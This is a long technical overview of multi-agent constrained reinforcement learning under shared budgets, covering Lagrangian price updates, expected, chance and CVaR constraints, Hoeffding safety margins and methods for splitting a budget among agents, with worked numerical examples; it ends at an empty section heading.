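# Shared budgets in multi-agent constrained reinforcement learning

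## Background: constrained learning and what changes when the limit is shared

Multi-agent constrained reinforcement learning is the study of how several software agents can learn by trial and error while their combined behaviour stays within stated limits. A shared budget, or joint limit, is a single upper bound on a cost that several agents contribute to. The cost can be electricity from one cable, processor time, money, or the probability of an accident.

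Electricity grids are the usual example of a shared limit. As de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues explain in *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (2021), electric cars and heat pumps can push a neighbourhood's daily peak above what the local network can carry. But a car is typically parked for longer than it needs to charge, so there is some flexibility in when its charger draws power. The chargers affect one another only through the network they share.

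An edge server is a computer near mobile devices that takes over some of their work. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman, 2025) models a system in which each device decides at every step whether to run a task itself, send it to the server, or wait. A device benefits from sending a task if no others do, but if many send tasks at once, the server overloads and all of them do worse.

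Warehouse fleets have the same structure, with chargers in place of the server. *Fleet-Level Battery-Health-Aware Scheduling for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) treats the problem as scheduling rather than learning, and simulates a 100 by 50 metre warehouse where 2 to 12 robots share 1 to 4 chargers.

### One learner with one limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. Learning consists of adjusting π so that the expected total reward goes up:

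J(π) = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over everything random, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Reward alone is an awkward way to express a limit. A designer could subtract a penalty for every kilowatt-hour, but how large should it be? If it is too small the agent overdraws, and if it is too large the agent hardly does anything. The constrained Markov decision process leaves the reward as it is and adds a second signal, the cost, with its own expected total C(π). The problem becomes:

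maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the budget. The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which Routledge describes as the study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. One of Altman's results is that in a finite problem some optimal policy looks only at the current state, though it may have to randomize. That makes sense: if one action overshoots the budget and the other leaves part of it unused, a mixture of the two can land on d exactly. The unused part, d − C(π), is the slack.

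Most learning algorithms handle the constraint by folding it back into the objective with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

This expression is the Lagrangian. For any fixed λ, the term λ·d does not depend on the policy, so the agent can train with an ordinary algorithm on the modified reward r − λ·c. Between rounds of training the algorithm measures the cost and adjusts the weight:

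λ ← max(0, λ + β·(cost − d))

where β is a step size. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, interpret λ as a price, and the update shows why. When the agent spends more than d, each unit of cost becomes more expensive in terms of reward, and the least valuable uses stop being worth it. When the agent spends less than d, the price falls and some of those uses come back. The max(0, ·) stops the price from going negative, which would amount to paying the agent to consume. If the agent has slack even at a price of zero, λ simply stays at zero.

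For example, suppose a learner gains a reward of 10x − x²/2 from using x units and has a budget of 6. At price λ, its best choice is x = 10 − λ. If λ starts at 0 and β = 0.5, the learner first uses 10 units, which is 4 too many, so λ rises to 2. Use then drops to 8, λ rises to 3, and use drops to 7. The values converge to λ = 4 and x = 6. At that point, the price is also roughly the reward the learner would gain from one more unit of budget, about 4 units.

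With β = 2, the price rises from 0 to 8 and use falls to 2 units. The price then falls back to 0, use returns to 10, and the cycle repeats forever. Average use is exactly 6, but every other round exceeds the limit by 4 units, and the average reward is 34, compared with 42 for steady use of 6. Whether such a learner respects its budget depends on whether the designer wanted the limit to hold on average or in every round.

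The oscillation is a problem beyond toy examples. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls instability a broadly recognized challenge even for methods with a single multiplier. One remedy uses a controller from engineering that responds to the accumulated overrun and its trend as well as its current size.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that constrained Markov decision processes have no duality gap, so in theory the best result obtainable with the right Lagrange multiplier (the penalty per unit of the limited quantity) equals the best result of the original constrained problem. This guarantee assumes unlimited data, and after finite training the multiplier can be somewhat off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a factory that must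 limit its carbon emissions. The exact multiplier is 1.20, but the learned one rose from zero and settled near 1.40. The learner still met its limit, cutting emissions from about 99 to 28 while its reward fell from about 258 to 178. The exact solution randomizes between dirty and clean energy in one state, and the learner found only a deterministic approximation.

### Several learners in one environment

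The constrained Markov game extends this model to several agents. Each agent has its own actions and policy, and the environment's transitions depend on all the agents' actions. The agents may share a reward or have separate ones. In most of this work the joint policy is a product policy, meaning each agent randomizes independently of the others.

Costs can enter the game in two quite different ways. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, give every agent limits of its own:

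Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for each agent i

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, also use individual limits, while their agents maximize a common sum of rewards. A shared budget replaces the list of limits with a single one:

C₁(π) + C₂(π) + … + C_N(π) ≤ d

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) uses this form. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) is more general. It sets one budget per episode on a single cost function of the joint state and joint action, and that function need not be a sum of individual parts. A collision between two robots, for instance, has no natural division into a part for each robot.

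Agents can still affect one another when each has its own limit. Gu and colleagues point out that a car that runs a red light may cause no immediate danger to others, but the traffic it disrupts can produce hazards later. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) gives an example from radio networks, where each base station has an energy budget and each phone has a budget for switching between stations. The choice of which phone connects to which station uses up both. Still, an agent with its own limit has a fixed number to compare its cost with, while an agent under a shared budget has no such number of its own.

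In separable problems, the shared budget is the only link between the agents, and no agent affects another's states or rewards. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues list buildings on a common grid, processes on a common computer and vehicles at a common depot as examples. If the limit were removed, each agent could learn alone without any loss. Fox and colleagues' edge server problem falls just outside this class because congestion there changes the rewards directly.

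### Who sees what during training

A designer also has to decide how much the agents may know about each other. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) distinguishes three arrangements, including full centralization and full decentralization. Full centralization treats the team as one large agent. This requires constant communication, and the number of joint actions grows so quickly with the number of agents that ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million. Full decentralization lets each agent learn by itself, but each agent's environment then keeps changing because the others are learning too.

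Centralized training with decentralized execution is the most common compromise. During training, the algorithm may use any available information, including the other agents' observations and policies. Afterward, each agent acts only on what it can observe locally. Amato traces the idea to research on planning and notes that nobody has defined it formally. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a typical version, in which "critics" that estimate how well the agents are doing use information from all of them, while the "actors" that choose actions use only their own. The designer can discard the critics after training, so their reliance on central information does no harm.

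Constrained methods usually add a second critic for the cost, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for the single-agent case. When agents share a budget, a central cost critic is useful because it can estimate their total cost. After training, however, there may be no agent that observes this total, so if conditions have changed, the agents may overrun the budget without any sign of it in their own observations.

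In *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Diddigi, Reddy and colleagues (2019) introduced what they describe as the first multi-agent actor-critic methods for constrained cooperative games, in fully centralized, fully independent and mixed versions. Their tests had two agents each. In a navigation task with a limit of 0.1 on expected collisions, the centralized and independent versions finished at 0.044 and 0.034. The mixed version performed the task best but finished at 0.132, about a third over the limit. Nearly satisfying the constraint was the standard at the time. Each method was trained only once, so the ranking means little.

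Three further lines of work followed in 2021. Safe Dec-PG had neighbouring agents agree on common parameters over a network, CMIX added limits on peak violations to an existing cooperative method, and Gu and colleagues published MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with a set of robot benchmarks. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues count at most 5 agents in the Safe Dec-PG experiments and 8 in those of Gu and colleagues. They reached 1,000 in their own experiments by restricting themselves to separable problems. Team sizes have grown much less in problems where the agents interact. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) tested teams of up to 10.

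### Three learners and twelve units

A very small example is enough to show what sharing adds. Three learners draw on one resource. Learner i gains

aᵢ·x − x²/2

from using x units, with a = 10, 7 and 4. The first sliver of the resource is worth aᵢ per unit to learner i, and the value of further use falls steadily until it reaches zero at x = aᵢ. Together the learners may use at most 12 units. They could be three buildings under one grid cap, which is also one of the test cases in Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*. The example has no changing states and no randomness, so it is about as easy as a separable problem can get.

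With no limit, each learner stops where further use is worth nothing to it:

| Learner | a | Units used | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Second | 7 | 7 | 24.5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | | 21 | 82.5 |

The group's welfare is the sum of the rewards before any penalty, which here is 82.5. Total use is 21 units against a limit of 12, so the group must cut its use by 9 units.

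Three agents sharing a limit of 12 units could meet it by using 4 each, or by using 10, 2 and 0. The limit doesn't determine which split is right, and an agent that knows only its own gains can't work out its proper share. In smart-grid experiments, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues found that independently trained agents without communication satisfied the capacity constraint only by postponing their demand indefinitely.

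How much each agent can use depends on how much the others use. If the first learner takes 10 units, the other two have 2 between them; if it takes 5, they have 7. De Nijs and colleagues observe that an agent does not need to know who is using the resource, only whether the others' total leaves enough room. But that total keeps changing during training. As Cao and colleagues put it, one learner's update shifts the feasible set for the others. An amount that was safe in one round of training can therefore break the budget in the next, even if the learner using it has not changed.

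A joint cost does not show which learner caused it. In the three-learner example, a meter on the common supply reads 21, but it would also read 21 if each learner had taken 7. Individual meters would solve this, because the total is the sum of the learners' separate costs. They would not help with Gu and colleagues' example of two cars that enter an unprotected junction at the same moment, where either car alone would have been fine. Kushwaha and colleagues still list how to assign blame for safety violations as an open research question.

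**Self-interested agents may exploit others' restraint.** Suppose the second and third learners cut back to 2 units each. That leaves 8 for the first, and if it maximizes only its own reward, it will take all 8 and earn 48, nearly as much as with no limit. The second learner's reward drops from 24.5 to 12, and the third's from 8 to 6. The group uses exactly 12 units, so the multiplier does not rise. This free-riding does not arise in a team that maximizes a common reward, but such a team still has the other three problems.

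## Writing down the shared limit

To turn "at most 12 units" into a complete limit, a designer has to decide what counts as a unit, what period the limit applies to, which agents it covers, and how strictly it must hold. These decisions come before any learning, and some of them rule out whole families of methods.

### What counts, and over what period

Cao and colleagues limit a different quantity in each of their four test cases. The three buildings share a grid cap. Four hundred agents each restock one product, with caps on rejected orders along two warehouse-store links. Seven harvesters draw on a common resource under one shared cost, and four cars have a limit on their rate of safety events.

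The same violation can be measured in several ways. Suppose three robots carry a load that overlaps a wall by 3 centimetres at one step and by 2 at the next. The number of bad steps is 2, the summed overlap is 5 centimetres and the peak is 3 centimetres. *SafeDiSTL* uses the peak, so a violation adds to the cost only when it exceeds the worst one so far in the episode. This suits crashes but would be a poor way to measure electricity use, where every hour over the limit matters.

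*SafeDiSTL* also drops the discount factor γ from the cost, so a peak counts the same whenever it occurs. Many formulations keep the discount. With γ = 0.99, a unit used at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a unit, so agents can meet the discounted limit by postponing their use instead of reducing it. In their 2021 survey, de Nijs and colleagues point out that most constrained planning algorithms for partly hidden states discount the cost, and that this is not always appropriate in practice.

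The same survey separates limits by what happens to the resource after use. Write cᵢₜ for the cost of agent i at step t. Money is gone once the agents have spent it, so all steps draw on one stock. This is a budget constraint:

Σₜ Σᵢ cᵢₜ ≤ L

Bandwidth, road space and the capacity of a cable renew, so each step starts with the full amount. De Nijs and colleagues call this an instantaneous constraint; "capacity" is a shorter name for it:

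Σᵢ cᵢₜ ≤ L for every step t

The broader term "shared budget" covers both budgets, which limit total use across steps, and capacities, which limit use at each step. In the three-learner example, a budget of 24 units over two steps would allow the learners to use 21 units now and 3 later, but a capacity of 12 units per step would not.

Formally, a capacity is a budget that only one step can draw on, so budgets are the more general case. But a capacity that applies in each of 24 hours is 24 separate constraints, and the agents may have reasons to trade one hour against another. With a budget that spans many steps, good decisions depend on how much is left, so someone has to keep track of the remaining amount while the agents are running.

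### Which agents the limit covers

A limit need not cover everyone. MASA's *Constrained Markov Game (CMG)* documents a software monitor that lets a designer define several budgets, each over its own group of agents:

B_k = Σ cᵢ over the agents i in group k

The groups may overlap, so one agent's cost can count toward several budgets. Suppose the first two of the three learners also share a transformer that can carry 9 units. If the three learners use 6, 4 and 2 units, they meet the joint limit of 12 but overload the transformer, because the first two use 10 between them. The transformer's limit applies only to those two, while the joint limit applies to all three.

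The monitor computes each agent's cost from labels attached to that agent and then adds the costs. This works well for electricity but less well for collisions, because if the environment labels both robots with the same crash, the monitor counts it twice against the budget.

### How firm the guarantee is

The environment and the policies are usually random, so the same policies produce different costs in different runs. Let C be the group's total cost over a run, Cₜ its cost at step t, and d the limit. The main options are:

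| Guarantee | Formula |
|---|---|
| Limit on the expected total | E[C] ≤ d |
| Limit at every step | Cₜ ≤ d for every t |
| Limit on the probability of excess | P(C > d) ≤ δ |
| Limit on conditional value at risk | CVaR_δ(C) ≤ d |
| Limit that holds in every run | P(C ≤ d) = 1 |

The weak version of the step limit requires E[Cₜ] ≤ d for every t, and the strong version requires Cₜ ≤ d at every step of every run.

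The expected total is the easiest to work with because it equals the sum of the agents' expected costs, however those costs depend on each other. It is also the weakest. A group that uses nothing in 99 runs and 5,000 units in the hundredth averages 50 units per run.

A chance constraint limits the probability that the total exceeds the budget d, but not the size of the excess. With d = 50 and δ = 5%, a group could use 40 units in 95% of runs and 1,000 in the rest. It would meet the chance constraint with an expected use of 88 units, so a chance constraint does not guarantee that even expected use stays within the budget.

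Chance constraints are awkward for learning algorithms, which mostly handle expected sums. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a conversion for the case where certain states are unsafe. Over the T + 1 steps of a run, each unsafe state has a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) and each safe state has a cost of −δ/(T+1), so the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of any unsafe step. With discounting, this holds only up to an error that shrinks as γ approaches 1.

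The conversion works in only one direction. A policy that becomes unsafe in 2% of runs, and then stays unsafe for ten steps, has an expected 0.2 unsafe steps per run. For δ = 5%, it meets the original constraint but fails the converted test.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost in the worst fraction δ of runs:

CVaR_δ(C) = E[C | C ≥ VaR_δ(C)]

Here VaR_δ(C), the value at risk, is the cost at which the worst fraction δ of runs begins. If the average cost of the worst 5% of runs is within d, at most 5% of runs can exceed d, so a CVaR limit implies the chance constraint with the same δ. CVaR also depends on the size of the overrun, so the group that sometimes uses 1,000 units has a CVaR of 1,000.

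The strictest option leaves no room for chance. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the version in the table, where the total at the end must be within the limit with probability 1. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, require the running total to stay within it at every moment as well:

P(C₁ + … + C_h ≤ d for every step h) = 1

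If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so the two versions are equivalent. They differ when agents can replenish the resource, for example by recharging a common battery. McMahan and Zhu give each player its own budget but allow a player's cost to depend on everyone's actions, so a shared limit is the special case in which every player's cost is the group total.

McMahan and Zhu prove that just finding a joint policy that meets such limits is NP-hard, even for two players with opposed interests, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Policies that meet a limit only in expectation cannot be used instead, because they can violate the strict limit by any amount. An efficient algorithm exists if the designer accepts approximate compliance and the largest possible cost is not too big relative to the budget.

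Agents that randomize independently, as in a product policy, can exceed a shared limit. Suppose two agents have 3 units left between them, and each can use either 0 or 3. If each decides by tossing its own fair coin, both use 3 units a quarter of the time and overrun the limit.

Memory is another complication. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) shows that even a single agent must keep track of what it has already spent as well as its current state.

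None of these formulas specifies when the guarantee begins. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies problems in which the constraint must hold with certainty during training too. A learner that starts with a penalty of zero and raises it after each overrun cannot guarantee this.

### Which planning methods fit which limit

De Nijs and colleagues sort planning algorithms for separable problems mainly by whether the limit is soft or hard and whether agents can communicate while they act. A soft limit has to hold only in expectation, while a hard limit has to hold in every run.

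| Approach | Communication while acting | Limits it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic preallocation: divide the resource by expected use | Not needed | Soft only |
| Deterministic preallocation: give each agent an amount it never exceeds | Not needed | Soft or hard |
| Online or hybrid allocation: decide or correct during operation | Needed | Soft or hard |

All three approaches can handle budgets or capacities, but many individual algorithms handle only one. An online method by Meuleau and colleagues (1998) hands out units from a common stock and supports only budgets. Ross and Varadarajan (1989) use a linear program that rules out violations in every run, but it supports only capacities. De Nijs and colleagues find it surprising that so few methods for hard limits deal with capacities, which are arguably the simplest case because past use doesn't matter.

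A linear program finds the best plan under soft limits in polynomial time. Under hard limits, the exact method for dividing the resource in advance needs yes-or-no variables, and its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of agents, time steps and levels of use. One program can include both kinds of limit, so a designer can use the slower method only for the few limits that really are hard.

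Soft limits are often good enough. De Nijs and colleagues note that a short overload on a grid only warms the equipment, and that an advertiser who runs many campaigns may care only about average spending. If an overload would cause a blackout, the limit should be hard. Their survey assumes that the planner already knows how the environment works. In 2021, they described safe learning with several agents as under-explored.

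### A hundred agents and fifty units

An example shows how much these guarantees differ. A hundred machines share 50 units. Each machine has a job with probability one half, independently of the others, and each job uses one unit. If the machines run every job, their expected use is 50, so they meet a limit of 50 on expected use. But their total use exceeds 50 in 46% of cases, and it averages about 60 in the worst 5% of cases.

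One remedy is to plan for less than the true limit. De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs*, calculate how much less from Hoeffding's inequality. If independent agents each use between 0 and cᵢ units, then

P(total ≥ expected total + m) ≤ exp(−2m² / Σcᵢ²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to the tolerated probability α and solving for m gives the margin:

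m = √( ln(1/α) · Σcᵢ² / 2 )

For a hundred machines with cᵢ = 1 and α = 0.05, this is √(3.00 × 100 / 2), or about 12.2. The machines should plan for an expected use of 37.8 units, which means turning away about a quarter of their jobs. (The 2017 paper prints the formula with cᵢ in place of cᵢ². The two agree when use is 0 or 1, but if agents can use more than one unit at a time, the printed margin is too small.)

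Under each guarantee, the machines can plan for roughly this much expected use:

| Guarantee for the 50 units | Expected use |
|---|---|
| Expected use at most 50 | 50 |
| Chance of excess at most 5%, calculated exactly | about 42 |
| Average of the worst 5% at most 50 | about 40 |
| Chance of excess at most 5%, by Hoeffding's inequality | 37.8 |
| At most 50 in every run, without communication | 25 |

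In all but the last row, every machine turns away the same share of its jobs. The last row is so low because only 50 machines can have permission to use a unit, and on average half of them have no job.

Hoeffding's margin is larger than it needs to be here. With an expected use of 37.8, the true chance of going over 50 is around 0.5%, a tenth of the risk the designer would accept. The inequality holds for every distribution between 0 and cᵢ, so the margin can't be tightened to fit the actual one.

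The margin grows only with the square root of the number of agents, so larger groups give up a smaller share of the limit. Ten thousand machines with a limit of 5,000 units need a margin of 122 units, or 2.4% of the limit, compared with 24% for a hundred machines. Ten machines with a limit of 5 units would have to give up 3.9 units.

The bound also depends on the agents being independent. Heaters in one neighbourhood tend to switch on together on a cold evening, so their use is correlated. In the extreme case where all hundred machines have jobs at the same time, an expected use of 37.8 means that they all run together 38% of the time, and total use is 100 whenever they do.

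The tolerance α applies to each constraint separately. If the 50 units are an hourly capacity and the hours are independent, a 5% chance of overload in each hour gives a 71% chance of at least one overload in a day. Limiting the daily chance to 5% by dividing the tolerance equally among the hours raises the margin from 12.2 to 17.6 units.

De Nijs and colleagues reduce the excess caution by relaxing the bound in steps. They compute policies for the reduced limit, simulate them many times, and count how often total use exceeds the real limit. If this happens less often than α allows, they raise the reduced limit and plan again, stopping when the simulated frequency reaches α.

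They tested both versions on four problems. One is an artificial lottery in which about one agent is expected to win, and the winner needs the only prize to collect a reward. A fixed division assigns the prize before the winner is known, so its value falls in proportion to 1/n as the number of agents n grows. Hoeffding's bound also gave low value, with a violation rate far below the 5% tolerance. The relaxed version kept a constant value and a stable violation rate at a stricter tolerance of 0.5%.

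In the heating problem, which had 24 hourly power limits, both methods for fixed division ran past the one-hour time limit with only four agents. Plans made with Hoeffding's bound violated the power limits about a tenth as often as the tolerance allowed. In a problem where Mars rovers share tools, the relaxed version with enough agents earned nearly as much reward as planning for expected use and had about a hundredth of the violations.

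The largest problem was an advertising campaign with one budget shared by 1,000 customers, each modelled as an agent. Planning for expected use exceeded the budget half the time, much as in the worked example. The relaxed version reduced violations considerably and lost very little value.

The relaxation is practical, but de Nijs and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 survey that it relies on simulated estimates and cannot strictly guarantee the violation probability. Agents can also correct the plan during operation. In *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, de Nijs and Stuckey (2020) have the agents replan only when the risk of a violation becomes too high, which takes less computation than replanning all the time.

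### Limiting the worst outcomes

In *Risk-Constrained Planning for Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Resources*, Gautier, Rigter and colleagues (2023) instead limit the CVaR of the total cost. To their knowledge, nobody had done this for several agents before. Their method, RCA, changes one agent's policy at a time. They could have applied an existing single-agent method by treating the group as one large agent, but that method would have to track every combination of states along with the cost so far.

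It relies on a quantity from finance, the risk contribution. Agent i's contribution is its own average cost in the runs where the group's total is among the worst:

RCᵢ = E[Cᵢ | C ≥ VaR_δ(C)]

These contributions add up exactly to the group's CVaR. In an example from Gautier and colleagues, two agents have costs with the same spread but averages of 0 and 3. The CVaR of their total cost at δ = 5% is 8.8. The first agent contributes 2.9, about a third, even though its average cost is 0, and the second contributes 5.9.

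RCA starts with policies that ignore cost and simulates them to estimate the CVaR and each agent's contribution. If the CVaR is too high, the algorithm picks the agent with the largest contribution relative to its expected reward, gives it a slightly lower target, and computes a new policy for that agent alone. It then simulates the group again and repeats until the CVaR is below the limit.

To plan for one agent at a time, RCA replaces the other agents' varying use with a constant based on their risk contributions, and it assumes that the start of the worst 5% hardly moves when one policy changes a little. These simplifications can lead to worse policies, but they are less likely to make the group exceed the limit, because the algorithm checks the whole group's simulated CVaR before it stops. That check is an estimate from 1,000 sampled bad runs, so it doesn't prove that the group will stay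 within the limit.

Gautier and colleagues tested RCA in a maze where robots earn rewards by reaching task locations. An ordinary move succeeds 40% of the time and uses none of a shared resource, while a careful move succeeds 95% of the time and uses one unit. When applied to the whole group, the single-agent method could not solve problems larger than two robots on a 5 by 5 grid within 5,000 seconds. RCA solved problems with larger mazes and groups and kept the CVaR within the limit.

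RCA earned slightly more on the small cases that both methods could solve, but only because the other method used a coarser stopping rule to save time. The evidence that RCA comes close to the best possible result therefore comes from very small problems.

The second test was a version of the advertising problem shortened to 30 steps. RCA met the CVaR limit for every number of agents and every budget that Gautier and colleagues tried, though they ran each setting only once. Planning took longer when the budget was tight, because the algorithm starts from unconstrained policies and has to reduce their spending from there.

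### Costs that add up and costs that exist only jointly

Hoeffding's margin and risk contributions both assume that the total is a sum of separate costs, one per agent. This holds for electricity, money and processor time, but not for a collision or a load that three robots drop.

In a less obvious example from *SafeDiSTL*, four robots must stay in radio contact while they pass through two gaps. The cost depends on the longest link in the shortest network that connects them all, and that link must not exceed 3.325 metres. Whether one robot's position is acceptable therefore depends entirely on where the other three are.

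Even an additive quantity can turn into a joint cost if the designer defines the cost as the excess over the limit. Without a limit, the three learners use 10, 7 and 4 units, which is 9 more than the 12 available. Removing only the first learner would reduce this excess by 9 units, removing only the second by 7, and removing only the third by 4. These reductions add up to 20, more than twice the actual excess, so the excess is not additive even though use is. It is therefore usually better to put the limit on use and let the algorithm compare the total with 12.

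Probabilities have a similar problem. No machine in the worked example could exceed 50 units alone, so the 46% chance that the machines exceed it together is not a sum of individual chances. De Nijs and colleagues note that a chance constraint therefore links the agents' planning problems even when nothing else does. Accidents are easier to handle, because the chance that at least one agent has an accident is at most the sum of the individual chances, and a designer can limit or penalize that sum instead.

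When a cost is defined only for the agents' joint action, the budget can't be divided among them in advance, and the linear programs for separable problems no longer apply. A common penalty still works in principle. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024), for instance, the agents receive joint costs after each joint action and try to keep each cost's expected total within a limit. But a robot that did nothing wrong then receives the same penalty as the one that let go of the load.

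## Splitting the budget into per-agent limits in advance

If each agent has a cost of its own, a designer can avoid a common penalty by giving agent i a per-agent limit dᵢ, with

d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N = d

Each agent then learns alone under Cᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ dᵢ, using single-agent methods. If every agent stays within its limit, the group stays within the budget. But if the individual limits hold only on average, so does the joint limit.

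When each agent has a fixed limit, the agents don't need to communicate, and one agent's training no longer changes what another may use. Overruns are easy to trace, because the group can exceed the budget only if at least one agent has exceeded its own limit. Fixed limits also keep working when messages fail, so *Resource-constrained Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, 2019) suggests them as a backup for systems that normally divide the resource during operation.

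### What an equal split wastes

The simplest split gives every agent the same amount. In the three-learner example, that is 4 units each:

| Learner | Units | Reward | Value of a further unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 32 | 6 |
| Second | 4 | 20 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 60 | |

The last column gives aᵢ − x, the rate at which each learner's reward grows as it uses more of the budget. This rate falls with use, so one extra unit raises the first learner's reward by 5.5. Taking that unit from the third learner lowers its reward by 0.5, so the transfer raises welfare from 60 to 65.

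Such transfers help as long as the values in the last column differ. They are all equal to 3 when the learners have 7, 4 and 1 units, which is also what the learners would choose for themselves at a price of 3 per unit. Welfare is then 69, so the equal split wastes 9, or 13% of what the group could earn. For these reward functions, the waste is half the sum of the squared differences from the average value of 3:

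½ · (3² + 0² + 3²) = 9

The best split for the group is worse for the third learner, whose reward falls from 8 to 3.5. De Nijs notes that maximizing the sum can give everything to one agent, which may be unacceptable if the agents act for different people. One alternative is to maximize the lowest reward first and the total second. The third learner would then keep its 4 units, the others would have 5.5 and 2.5, and welfare would be 62.25.

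### Finding the split from value curves

In the example, a formula gives the value of another unit of budget, but in most real problems that value depends on a long series of uncertain decisions. Boutilier and Lu address this with the budgeted Markov decision process in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. For each agent, they compute V(s, b), the best expected reward from state s with budget b, for every b rather than for one fixed budget. They build on *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, in which Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues also solved each task separately for different amounts of the resource.

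The computation runs backward from the last step:

1. For each possible action, subtract the action's cost from the budget.
2. Divide the rest among the states that could come next, starting with the state where a unit of expected spending adds the most value.
3. Compare the actions and keep the best one for each budget, or a random mixture of two if that earns more.

When a budget falls between the costs of two policies, an agent can choose between them at random. If an advertisement costs 4 units and brings in 8, an agent with a budget of 1 can show it a quarter of the time, for an expected return of 2. The curve of value against budget is therefore made up of straight segments, each no steeper than the one before.

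The algorithm divides the shared budget by starting every agent at zero and repeatedly extending the budget of the agent whose next segment is steepest. This finds the best split because each agent's segments never get steeper as its budget grows. In the three-learner example, the first learner's successive units are worth 9.5, 8.5, 7.5 and so on, while the second learner's start at 6.5 and the third's at 3.5. Choosing the twelve most valuable units gives seven to the first learner, four to the second and one to the third.

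Boutilier and Lu tested this on a simulated advertising campaign with 1,000 customers, each modelled as a separate process. The customers started spread evenly over 12 states of interest in the product.

| Total budget | Value, optimized split | Value, equal split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39,819 | 36,997 | 7.6% |
| 2,000 | 44,560 | 40,312 | 10.5% |
| 5,000 | 53,178 | 47,142 | 12.8% |
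| 10,000 | 58,357 | 53,774 | 8.5% |

If all the customers start in the same state, the two splits are identical, so the gain comes entirely from differences between agents.

Most of the computing time goes into the curves. For a problem with only 15 states and 50 steps, computing the exact curves took 1,055 seconds. Dropping nearly redundant segments in all but the last five steps reduced this to 29 seconds, with an error of at most 2.3%. Once the curves exist, dividing a budget takes about 1.5 milliseconds, so a designer can try different totals. The method needs a model of each agent's environment. Without one, a learner would have to estimate its reward at many budgets instead of just one.

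These limits hold only in expectation. In a run with 1,000 customers and a budget of 10 each, average spending was 10.01, but about a third of the customers went over budget. Total spending exceeded the shared budget in 13 of 30 simulated campaigns, once by 11.7%.

Boutilier and Lu also tried limiting spending on each customer to what remained of that customer's own budget. With a total budget of 10,000, this reduced the value from 18,110 to 6,329, because customers who turned out to be promising could no longer receive more than their share. On a much larger problem built from a real advertiser's data, the same rule reduced the value by less than 1%. The advertisements had little influence on those customers, and spending varied little from run to run. The loss from firm individual limits therefore depends on how unpredictable each agent's needs are.

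### Choosing the limits and the policies together

Giving out a resource piece by piece works when each further piece is worth less than the last. Equipment often doesn't meet this condition. If a rover needs both a drill and a battery pack to take a sample, neither item has value alone, so a method that hands out one item at a time has no basis for assigning the first.

In *Optimal Resource Allocation and Policy Formulation in Loosely-Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Dolgov and Durfee (2004) therefore choose the allocation and all the policies in one optimization. For each rover, the program has two kinds of variables. One is the expected number of times the rover takes each action in each state, which determines its policy and its reward. The other is a set of yes-or-no variables Δ, where Δₘₖ = 1 means that rover m receives item k. The program maximizes the sum of the rovers' rewards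 under three resource constraints:

- The rovers together receive no more of each item than the team has.
- No rover carries more weight than it can hold.
- For each rover m and item k, (expected uses of k by m) / X ≤ Δₘₖ.

X is an upper bound on the expected uses, so the left side of the last constraint lies between 0 and 1. If a rover's plan uses an item even rarely, Δₘₖ must be 1.

The problem is NP-complete because it includes the knapsack problem, in which you choose the most valuable items that fit in a knapsack. Dolgov and Durfee still found optimal plans for 15 rovers on a 10 by 10 grid in under 30 seconds on a 2004 desktop computer. A model that treated the team as one large agent would have needed about 10⁷⁴ numbers to describe the transitions. These tests measured only running time, so they don't show how much reward joint optimization gains over a simpler split.

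The same program can also limit the team's total expected use of fuel, energy and other consumables. Each agent's expected use under the best plan can then serve as its limit, though this limit again holds only in expectation.

### Learning under limits that are already set

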